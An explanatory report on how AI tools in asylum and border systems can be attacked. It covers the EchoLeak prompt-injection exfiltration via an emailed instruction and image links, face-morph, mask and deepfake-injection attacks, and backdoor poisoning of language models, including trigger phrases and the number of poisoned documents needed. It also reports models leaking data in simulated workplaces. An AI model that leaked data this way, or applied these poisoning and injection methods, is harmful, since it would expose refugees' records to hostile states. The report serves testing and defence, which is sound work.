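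A model can disclose data even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and recorded how often they sent data where it shouldn't go. GPT-6 Astra did so 4.3% of the time, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 14.1%. Adding instructions about when to ask the user for approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but barely changed Astra's, which was 4.5%. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary office work may be much lower. Still, the results are a reason not to leave access control to the model.

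### EchoLeak

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. An attacker needed to send only one email. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot's software would split a very long email into chunks, which made the attacker's text more likely to turn up in later searches.

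When an employee asked Copilot a question, the search could bring up part of the email alongside confidential material. The email contained planted instructions for the model to copy private data into the address of a web link. Any request to that address delivers the data to the attacker's server, and software that loads images automatically can make such a request without a click. Willison (2025), a software developer who has followed such attacks for years, describes this as an extended version of a trick already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the "zero-click" attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection and got around its removal of links.

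Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw by June 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Copilot had strict permission rules, but an attacker who controls the model's output can steal data through the employee's access.

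Willison argues that this danger arises whenever a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The Home Office summariser has the private data and takes in text from applicants. The department doesn't appear to have published the details that would show whether the system also has a way to send data out, such as whether the caseworker's screen loads images from the internet. An agency could stop this kind of theft by closing every such route, even if the model followed every planted instruction.

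### Testing for disclosure

To test for disclosure, testers plant canaries, which are artificial records they can recognise later. They invent several applicants with distinctive names, villages and relatives, and put them in files that a test user is not allowed to see. It is better to do this in a copy of the system, because an official using the live one might start work on a fictional claim. The testers then log in as the test user and ask ordinary questions, followed by questions aimed at the canaries. Finally, they plant an instruction in a document the user is allowed to read and ask the ordinary questions again.

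Afterwards they search for the canaries in the model's answers and in outgoing links, since EchoLeak carried data out in a web address. They also search the model's tool calls, the requests it generates for other software, for example to run a search or send an email. They can also check the logs for the text that the search software passed to the model. If a canary reached the model but not the answer, the system has still failed the test, because the access rule didn't work and the model only happened not to repeat the text.

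A search for exact names will miss some leaks. The model might translate a name, spell it differently or encode it in a link, or it might mention "a beekeeper whose brother lives in Lyon" without giving a name. Each canary should therefore have an unusual combination of facts, and a person should read a sample of the answers. The testers also need a second user who has permission to see the canaries. If that user can't find them either, the software may never have indexed the files, and the absence of leaks doesn't show that the records are protected.

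David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity once a system is in use, potentially including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can reveal them. An asylum agency that did this would create extra copies of its interviews and have to protect the logs as carefully as the case files.

### Are newer models becoming resistant?

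Developers now publish success rates for indirect injection, and the rates are falling quickly. Many of the figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company. Its attacks hide instructions in content processed by AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code or using a browser. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's figures come from its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's come from its September system card for GPT-6 Astra and are based on 1,810 selected attacks.

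| Model | Anthropic's figures | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | — |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different rates in the two columns, so the companies evidently used different attacks or settings. The rates therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

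A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 3% of cases (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The reported rate is lower, at 2.0%, which suggests that successes cluster in a few weak spots. An agency would want to know whether its own tool resembles one of them.

OpenAI's internal tests show a similar improvement, with indirect attacks succeeding 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. Discussing the Sol figure, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach.

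The same model can also be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. VentureBeat also reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that the company's safeguards cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. An agency that gets a model through another supplier's platform should check which safeguards come with it.

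Most of these numbers come from companies that sell the models, though government institutes have taken some part in the research. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition. Its co-authors include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the problem might be nearly over for browsers. David C had written in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded much the same that month.

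The new results don't refute David C, because Opus 5 still processes everything as one stream. A database that receives commands and data separately is protected even against inputs nobody has thought of, whereas the 129 scenarios show only that Opus 5 withstood the attacks Anthropic tried. An attacker who adapts to its defences may use others. But an agency can accept some risk if a successful attack would do limited damage. A 0.2% chance of a distorted summary might be tolerable if an official always reads the transcript too, but the same chance of sending applicants' addresses to a persecuting state would be unacceptable. David C advises that where the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a bad use for a language model.

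None of the rates above applies to the UK's asylum tools, which run on an older OpenAI model. A newer model would probably resist injection better, but the Home Office would have to run the paired-transcript test on its own summariser to find out by how much.

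## Can a face image or a voice recording deceive a border system?

Face-matching software at a border gate only computes how similar two faces are, so an instruction hidden in a photograph would have no effect on it. An attacker has to change or carefully choose one of the images so that the similarity score is wrong.

### How a face becomes a score

A face matcher is a neural network that turns each photograph into a biometric template, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. In training, developers adjust the network until photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people don't. A border gate makes one template from the passport photograph and another from a picture its camera takes on the spot. If the templates are a and b, a common measure of their similarity is

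s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The gate opens if s reaches a threshold t. (Agencies have to protect stored templates as well as photographs, since a thief may be able to rebuild a recognisable face from one.)

Raising t lowers the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts, but raises the false non-match rate, which is the share of comparisons of the same person that the software rejects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares matchers at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, as its *FATE MORPH* explains.

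Smugglers can choose a passport whose owner resembles the traveller, so they can do better than the false match rate for random pairs suggests. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 systems that match a selfie to an identity document. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only seven systems kept these false matches to an acceptable level. One of the better performers, Shufti, reported 50 in 250,000 attempts, or 1 in 5,000. Borrowing a lookalike's passport is therefore a sensible first attack to test, especially as it needs no technical skill.

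### Small changes that add up

When evasion relies on slight, carefully chosen changes, researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Write x for the brightness values in an image and δ for the changes to them. For small changes,

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is how much the score moves when value i rises by one step.

A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 brightness values, each on a scale of 0 to 255. Suppose that changing any value by one step moves a face matcher's score by a millionth (an invented figure). An attacker who shifts every value by two steps, each in the direction that helps, raises the score by 120,000 × 2 × 0.000001 = 0.24. That could lift the score from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.50, while the picture looked the same to an officer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.001,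 so a matcher that copes well with grainy photographs may still be easy to attack.

To find which changes to an image will deceive a face recognition model, an attacker needs the model's parameters, a similar model to practise on, or many chances to submit images and read the scores. A traveller at a gate learns only whether it opened. The gate also takes its own picture, so the attacker can't set individual pixels and has to wear something that still works as the angle and light change. In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did this with printed spectacle frames that made face recognition software identify the wearer as someone else. Their main attacks relied on full knowledge of the model. Glasses could also trigger a backdoor if someone had poisoned the model's training data.

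An officer can defeat the frames by asking the traveller to take them off. Border authorities don't appear to have published tests of their gates against such patterns.

### Three attacks and their test standards

Attackers have more practical options. They can put a morph in the passport, hold a mask or a printed photo up to the camera (a presentation attack), or replace the camera's picture with false video (an injection attack). Testers use a different standard for each. The standards for morphs and presentation attacks come from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and the one for injection attacks comes from CEN, a European standards body.

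| Attack | Standard | Measure of missed attacks | Measure of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | ISO/IEC 20059, published August 2025 | Morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) | Bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) |
| Presentation | ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023 edition | Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) |
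| Injection | CEN/TS 18099, published November 2024; ISO/IEC 25456 in draft | No rate in the ISO/IEC draft, which has testers record whether an attack worked and how hard it was | BPCER, or the false non-match rate if the test includes the matcher |

"Bona fide" means the person or photograph is genuine. A false alarm on a real traveller counts towards BPCER, and one on an unaltered photograph counts towards BSCER.

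### A passport that fits two people

If a passport office accepts a morph, it issues a genuine passport that two people can use. A smuggling network could pay a citizen to apply with a blend of their own face and a client's, then post the passport to the client. Making the picture is easy. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance for agencies, points out that phone apps can do it. The best morphs combine people of the same sex and similar age and race, which gives an officer looking at the photograph little reason to doubt it.

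An example with invented figures shows why a matcher accepts both people. Suppose two strangers' templates have a similarity of 0.1, and a new photograph of either person scores 0.8 against an old one. If the morph's template lies exactly halfway between theirs (real ones don't), a new photograph of either will score about 0.59 against it. With a threshold of 0.50, the gate opens for both. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would stop this morph, but it would also turn away honest travellers whose faces have changed since they got their passports.

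Over seven years, leading developers have markedly cut their matchers' miss rates but made them little or no less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. This may be because a matcher has to tolerate ageing, and a morph looks rather like a person who has aged. Agencies therefore need separate software to detect morphs.

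ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025) covers face, iris and finger images. It includes a way to measure a morphing method's "morphing attack potential", roughly how well its morphs fool matching systems. NIST has aligned its reporting with the standard in FATE MORPH, an ongoing evaluation of morph detectors submitted by developers. NIST tests the detectors on increasingly difficult morphs, including some made with methods it keeps secret so that nobody can train detectors on them.

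Single-image detectors look for traces of editing in the suspect photograph alone, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that they generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own techniques.

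Later results resembled that exception. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs, again at a 1% false alarm rate, when trained on examples from the same morphing software. On unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. Since the attacker chooses the software, it is safer for a passport office to plan for the lower figure.

Two-image detectors compare the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at the border gate. They depend less on traces left by a particular morphing program, and NIST found that the best of them caught 72% to 90% of morphs across different morphing tools. Mei Ngan, who works on the evaluation, said at a 2026 workshop that one leading two-image detector would catch roughly 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photos. NIST's online results table, last updated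 in January 2026, uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, so its miss rates aren't directly comparable with these figures.

Morphs are even harder to detect in paper photographs. Many passport offices scan prints that applicants send by post, and printing and scanning can hide the traces of editing. In the 2020 tests, most detectors missed few morphs among the scanned photos, but only by flagging nearly every photo. The false alarms on genuine photos made these detectors unusable for passport offices.

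### Why most alarms are false

If morphs are rare, most of a morph detector's alarms will be false, as with the filter for planted instructions. Suppose that one photo in 10,000 is a morph, and that a detector catches 80% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos. In a million photos, it would catch 80 of the 100 morphs and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine photos, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

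In general, if p is the share of photos that are morphs, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

To make half the alarms right in this example, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500, without missing any more morphs. The figure of one morph in 10,000 is an assumption, because Ngan and Grother say that the prevalence of morphs is unknown. They also say that the cases found so far came to light through traditional border and immigration checks. In one well-known case, activists in Germany got a blended photograph into a passport in 2018.

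An office that handled these million photos over 250 working days would have to investigate about 40 alarms a day and would find a morph roughly every three days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many staff the office has and what happens to the people it flags. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the detector's threshold based on both the risk and their capacity to investigate. If morphs are unlikely, a high threshold keeps false alarms manageable but misses more morphs. A lower threshold may suit online enrolment if anyone the software flags can easily come in and have a photo taken.

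A second check helps a good deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Another detector with the same error rates, used only on the flagged photos, would leave 64 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 39% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. A two-image detector may flag a photo taken nine years ago, and the face matcher may also give it a low score, because the person has aged.

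The guidance sets out what an officer at the border could do after a two-image alarm. Call the passport photo M and the gate's picture X. The officer takes a new, high-quality photo, Y, and runs the face matcher on each pair. For an honest traveller the scores should normally come out as

s(M, X) < s(M, Y) < s(X, Y)

because X and Y show the same face on the same day, and Y is a better picture than X. If s(M, Y) is far below the usual score for one person, and the passport is fairly new, M may be a morph. Surgery or an injury could have the same effect. The officer can also look for moles, scars and differences in the ears, or check fingerprints if the passport holds them.

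Prevention works better than any of this. If the passport office takes the photo itself, the applicant cannot submit a morph. That would help less against a hostile government, which issues its own passports. Ngan has also suggested running detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, which would give agencies some idea of how common morphs are.

### A mask or a screen in front of the camera

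In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera someone else's face on a printed photo, screen or mask. Software designed to detect this can be active or passive. Active software requires an action from the user, such as blinking or turning their head, while passive software only analyses the picture or video.

Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, testers calculate APCER separately for each type of fake, because an average could hide the weakness of a system that stops every printed photo but no silicone masks. The types differ greatly in difficulty. Facephi, a company that entered a DHS test, describes three classes, from easiest to hardest: printed photos and pictures on screens; paper masks and video playback; and sophisticated attacks that need specialised hardware and a lot of money.

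DHS tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, the same programme that tested selfie matching. Only one passive system met DHS's limit for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of genuine users. Among the active systems, Idemia's missed 3.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of genuine users. Another active system stopped every attack but wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

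DHS published the results without naming the companies, and most of those whose names are known chose to identify themselves. An agency whose supplier took part should ask which results are the supplier's.

Systems that check for presentation attacks can reject genuine users much more often when conditions are not good. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), which has a DHS co-author, tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. Vendors had set the systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. To pass, a system had to reject fewer than 3% on every phone.

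| Conditions | Systems that passed |
|---|---|
| Office light, with staff helping | 7 of 9 |
| Good light, volunteer alone with an app | 4 of 9 |
| Very low light, with staff helping | 1 of 9 |

One system rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of genuine users on iPhones. A genuine applicant who registers at night in a badly lit hostel could be rejected because of the lighting.

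Howard and colleagues tested no attacks, so their study can't show whether a mask also works better in the dark. But their results matter for security because an agency that gets too many complaints may make its detector less sensitive, which would let more masks through. Testers should therefore measure both APCER and BPCER at the setting the agency uses, with the phones and lighting that applicants actually have. A low APCER at one setting and a low BPCER at another don't show that the detector can achieve both at once.

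Detecting a live face also doesn't reveal a forged document. If a fake passport carries the impostor's own photo, the matcher will correctly find a match. DHS also tested document-checking software, and Biometric Update called those results "soberingly poor".

### False video in the data stream

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with another image or video before the software computes a template, so nothing false needs to appear in front of the camera. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft of an international standard, gives the example of a deepfake sent through a fake webcam during an online identity check. A presentation attack detector may miss an injected image because it has no paper edge or screen glare, and an injected recording of a real person shows a real, living face.

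Injection matters most where the attacker owns the device, as with the EU's travel apps. At a gate, the attacker would first have to get into the equipment or its connections. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider border systems fairly resistant to presentation attacks, but think their growing reliance on digital transmission could expose them to injection. The experts also warn that injection is easier to repeat in volume. A smuggler who finds a way to get false video into an app may be able to use it for every client until the developer fixes the flaw, instead of needing a new mask for each face.

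CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) gave Europe a specification for testing defences against injection attacks. Sweden's standards institute lists its own edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), as valid, and that edition does not cover presentation attacks. A supplier with a certificate for one type of attack may therefore never have been tested against the other. In July 2026, Biometric Update described the European specification as the only one in operation for injection attacks and said the ISO/IEC standard was still in development.

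The ISO/IEC draft builds on the European text. At the "substantial" level, a laboratory spends 25 working days on the test and tries at least two ways of getting data into the system and ten types of false image or video. The "high" level requires three ways of getting data in, 15 types of false image or video and at least 30 days. The laboratory also has genuine users try the system, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everybody.

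The draft has testers report an error rate for genuine users but not for attacks. Under the draft, a laboratory has found a vulnerability when an attack succeeds once, and has shown that an attacker can exploit it when the attack succeeds again. The laboratory then scores the attack's difficulty, with points for factors such as the time and expertise needed. This approach is reasonable for software flaws, because an attack that has worked twice can probably work many more times.

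An agency should still read the rules before relying on a pass. If the laboratory can't get any data into the system in the time allowed, it doesn't have to make any false videos, so the system may pass without being tested on deepfakes. Attacks harder than the level of the test also don't count against the product. The draft labels attacks "not practical" if only powerful organisations, such as intelligence agencies, could carry them out. That may be reasonable for a bank, but an asylum agency has to worry about foreign intelligence agencies. If it let applicants open their case files with a selfie, a persecuting state that had photographs of an applicant could try to open that person's file with a deepfake. The draft dates from April 2025, and the final standard may treat such attacks differently.

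### Estimating an age or a dialect

An age estimator takes one photograph and estimates the person's age in years, without comparing the face with anyone else's. The UK awarded a contract for facial age estimation in May 2026 and plans live trials for 2027. The important age threshold for asylum applicants is 18, because children get different housing, care and legal treatment.

Developers usually report accuracy as the mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and the true age. That figure describes people who aren't trying to fool the software. As an invented example, suppose estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age with a standard deviation of three years. A 20-year-old would then have a 25% chance of getting an estimate under 18 without doing anything. If a shave, a haircut and some make-up lowered the average estimate by one year, the chance would rise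 to 37%. Deception could also raise the estimate, if a trafficker wanted a child to pass as an adult.

A test could photograph volunteers of known age twice with the same camera, once looking normal and once trying to look younger or older. Testers would report the average change in estimated age and how many people's estimates moved across the age-18 threshold. They would also need to include people whose faces had aged through illness or hardship, so that officials didn't mistake the effects of a hard journey for a disguise. The UK doesn't appear to have published a test against deliberate deception.

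Germany's dialect recognition software has a similar gap. Such software typically measures features of the sounds in a recording and estimates a probability for each dialect it covers. It doesn't check who is speaking, so it has no earlier recording to compare with the new one. An official in the room should notice if somebody else spoke or the applicant played a recording, but might not recognise an imitated dialect, particularly if the official doesn't speak the language.

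Testers could ask native speakers to talk naturally and then to imitate a neighbouring dialect, and count how often the software identified the imitated dialect as the speaker's own. They should also record honest speakers with mixed backgrounds, such as people whose parents came from different regions or who spent years in a refugee camp abroad, because they may sound as inconsistent as an impostor. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 50 of 1,000 applicants lie about where they come from, and that the software's results contradict the claims of 80% of the liars and 10% of the honest applicants. That is 40 liars and 95 honest people, so about 70% of the applicants whose claims were contradicted would be telling the truth.

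Germany's asylum agency doesn't appear to have published any test in which speakers tried to deceive its dialect recognition software. Until it does, officials have no test results to support treating a match as proof that the speaker isn't imitating a dialect, or a mismatch as a sign of lying.

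## How does poisoned training data change a model, and how much is needed?

An attacker who can tamper with the training records can change the model itself, and every copy then has the fault. A mask or a planted instruction, by contrast, targets a model that is already trained and has to work each time. The number of false records needed to poison a model depends heavily on whether genuine records contradict them.

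### Why a few records can be enough

Training lowers a model's average error over all the training records. A false record that contradicts thousands of genuine ones therefore has little effect, because fitting it would increase the error on all of them. If the false record concerns something the genuine records never mention, no genuine records counteract its effect on the model.

Suppose that a case prioritisation tool estimates the probability p that a case is urgent (the tool and its numbers are invented):

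p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wt))

Here t is 1 if the file contains a certain odd phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The parameter b sets the estimate for ordinary cases, and w sets how much the phrase adds. In training, each record changes w by

η (y − p) t

where y is 1 if officials marked the case urgent and 0 if they didn't, and η is the size of the step. In an ordinary file t is 0, so the change is 0 whatever the officials decided. Only files with the phrase can move w.

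Suppose b starts at −2 and w at 0, so the tool gives every case a 12% chance of being urgent, and η is 0.5. An attacker adds files that contain the phrase, all marked urgent. After 10 of them, the tool rates any file with the phrase at 71%, and after 20 at 87%. The result is the same with a thousand genuine files or a million, as long as there are enough to hold b near −2. Files without the phrase still get 12%, so a test on ordinary cases would find nothing wrong.

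The toy model used earlier to explain deletion, the average age of four applicants, behaves differently. Their average was 30, and a fifth record with a false age of 80 would raise it to 40. Adding the same false record to 4,000 genuine ones with an average of 30 would raise the average by less than a week. Every record affects the model's only parameter, so the effect of poisoning depends on the attacker's share of the data.

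A real neural network falls between these two examples. It has no parameter reserved for the odd phrase, but has so many parameters that training can usually make some of them respond to a rare pattern and little else.

### What an attacker might want

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse for everyone. A contractor with a grudge might attach the wrong names to thousands of photographs so that the face matcher at a border fails more often. According to Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST, an attacker may have to mislabel a large percentage of the training data to do this, and the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

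Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage by training pairs of language models, one on clean text and one with a share ε of the text corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. In a smooth mathematical model a would be 2, so that doubling the corrupted share would quadruple the damage. The fitted a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The researchers suggest tentatively that this happens because rare examples carry much of what a model learns. For an attacker, the main point is that the damage depends on the share. A few hundred bad documents do less and less general harm as the collection grows.

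A targeted attack makes the model wrong about one person or a few. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, a web page about an experiment from 2018, gives the example of an attacker getting airport security to flag an unsuspecting traveller. Evasion wouldn't work here, because the attacker can't control what the traveller looks like at the checkpoint.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. A smuggling network might want a face matcher to accept anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses, or a summariser to leave out contradictions whenever the applicant uses a certain phrase.

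In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples but someone else labels them correctly. An attacker limited to this method can pursue any of these aims. An asylum applicant would be in this position if their voice recording, labelled by an honest linguist, were included in a dialect recogniser's training set.

A correctly labelled training example can still do harm. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, using a network that told dogs from fish. They altered a picture of a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network's internal representation of it resembled that of one particular fish. Anyone would still label the picture "dog". But training the network to classify the picture as a dog also moved its boundary between dogs and fish, so that it classified that particular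 fish as a dog too.

One such picture among 1,801 was enough in all 1,099 trials, and average accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network's parameters. The researchers also retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were pictures and could therefore fit every picture. When they retrained a whole network in a second experiment, about 50 poisoned pictures succeeded at most 60% of the time. An agency that bought a dialect recogniser and retrained only the last layer on its own recordings, a common way to save money, would be closer to the first experiment.

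### Stickers and reading glasses

The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, according to NIST. Backdoors in neural networks became a separate research topic in 2017.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a finished one. They first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoored network misread more than 99% of images with the trigger, while its error rate on normal digits hardly changed. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training data.

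They then trained a network on American traffic signs to classify stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed limit signs, which it did more than 90% of the time. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was close enough to that of a network trained on clean data to pass a normal acceptance test.

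The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of the American network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The retrained network got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right, slightly more than one built from a clean network, but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. Some of its internal units responded only to the trigger. Because the Swedish training pictures had no stickers, nothing in them would have changed this.

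A second 2017 study, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* by Chen, Liu and colleagues, tested attacks on face recognition. It assumed an attacker who knew neither the network nor its training data but could add some images, for example as a member of the team that collected them. The training set had about 600,000 images. Five poisoned images were enough to make the system identify images similar to one chosen picture as a person the attacker had picked. A trigger that other people could also use required about 50 poisoned images, or 0.008% of the total, and the attack then succeeded more than 90% of the time. One such trigger was an ordinary pair of reading glasses. The system recognised different people wearing them as the chosen person, but a different pair had no effect.

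This resembles the smugglers' ideal, but Chen and colleagues tested systems that pick a name from a fixed list of people, as a staff entrance might. A border gate compares two templates, usually of someone who wasn't in the training data, so the figure of 50 images doesn't directly apply to it.

### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers usually described the poison in a language model's training data as a percentage. That was reassuring because developers train larger models on more text, and most attackers couldn't write enough to make up a fixed percentage of such a large collection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

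The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained every version three times with different random settings, which gave 72 models.

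Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers tested this by having each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. An increase in perplexity of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

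With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text, and this did nothing to protect it. (The researchers tried no numbers between 100 and 250, so the smallest number that works could be anywhere in that range.)

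Souly and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned existing models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They saw the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service, but the attack required more poisoned examples.

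The researchers also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack passed 80% success when somewhere between 50 and 90 of them were poisoned. Curves fitted to the fine-tuning results suggest that the number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The researchers warn that other equations might fit about as well.

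Later training can weaken a backdoor. The team planted the German switch in Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then continued training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. Training on German questions with English answers cut the success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples cut it sharply in GPT-3.5-turbo. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and an agency that didn't know what an attacker had planted wouldn't know which examples to write.

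The gibberish is a more serious limit. The first caseworker to see nonsense from a summariser would notice it, whereas leaving out one contradiction is subtler and might take more examples to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that success with gibberish in a model of 13 billion parameters doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

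### Subtler goals

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answer that objection in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the general text used in the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

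The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the text was poisoned. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the difference comes from model size. The models almost never ran the command on ordinary prompts, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

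However, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, over 200 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250-document experiment. At that level, the attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero, but this is a much weaker result than 92.7%. An attacker with one attempt would also succeed less often than one with 32.

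The type of trigger made a large difference. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, worked for only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. The trigger that reached 92.7% was ordinary text of a kind that already appears in the victim's files. In an asylum system, the equivalent might be the name of a town. If a persecuting state planted such a backdoor, refugees from that town would set it off themselves, so the state wouldn't need an accomplice to say a code word at the interview.

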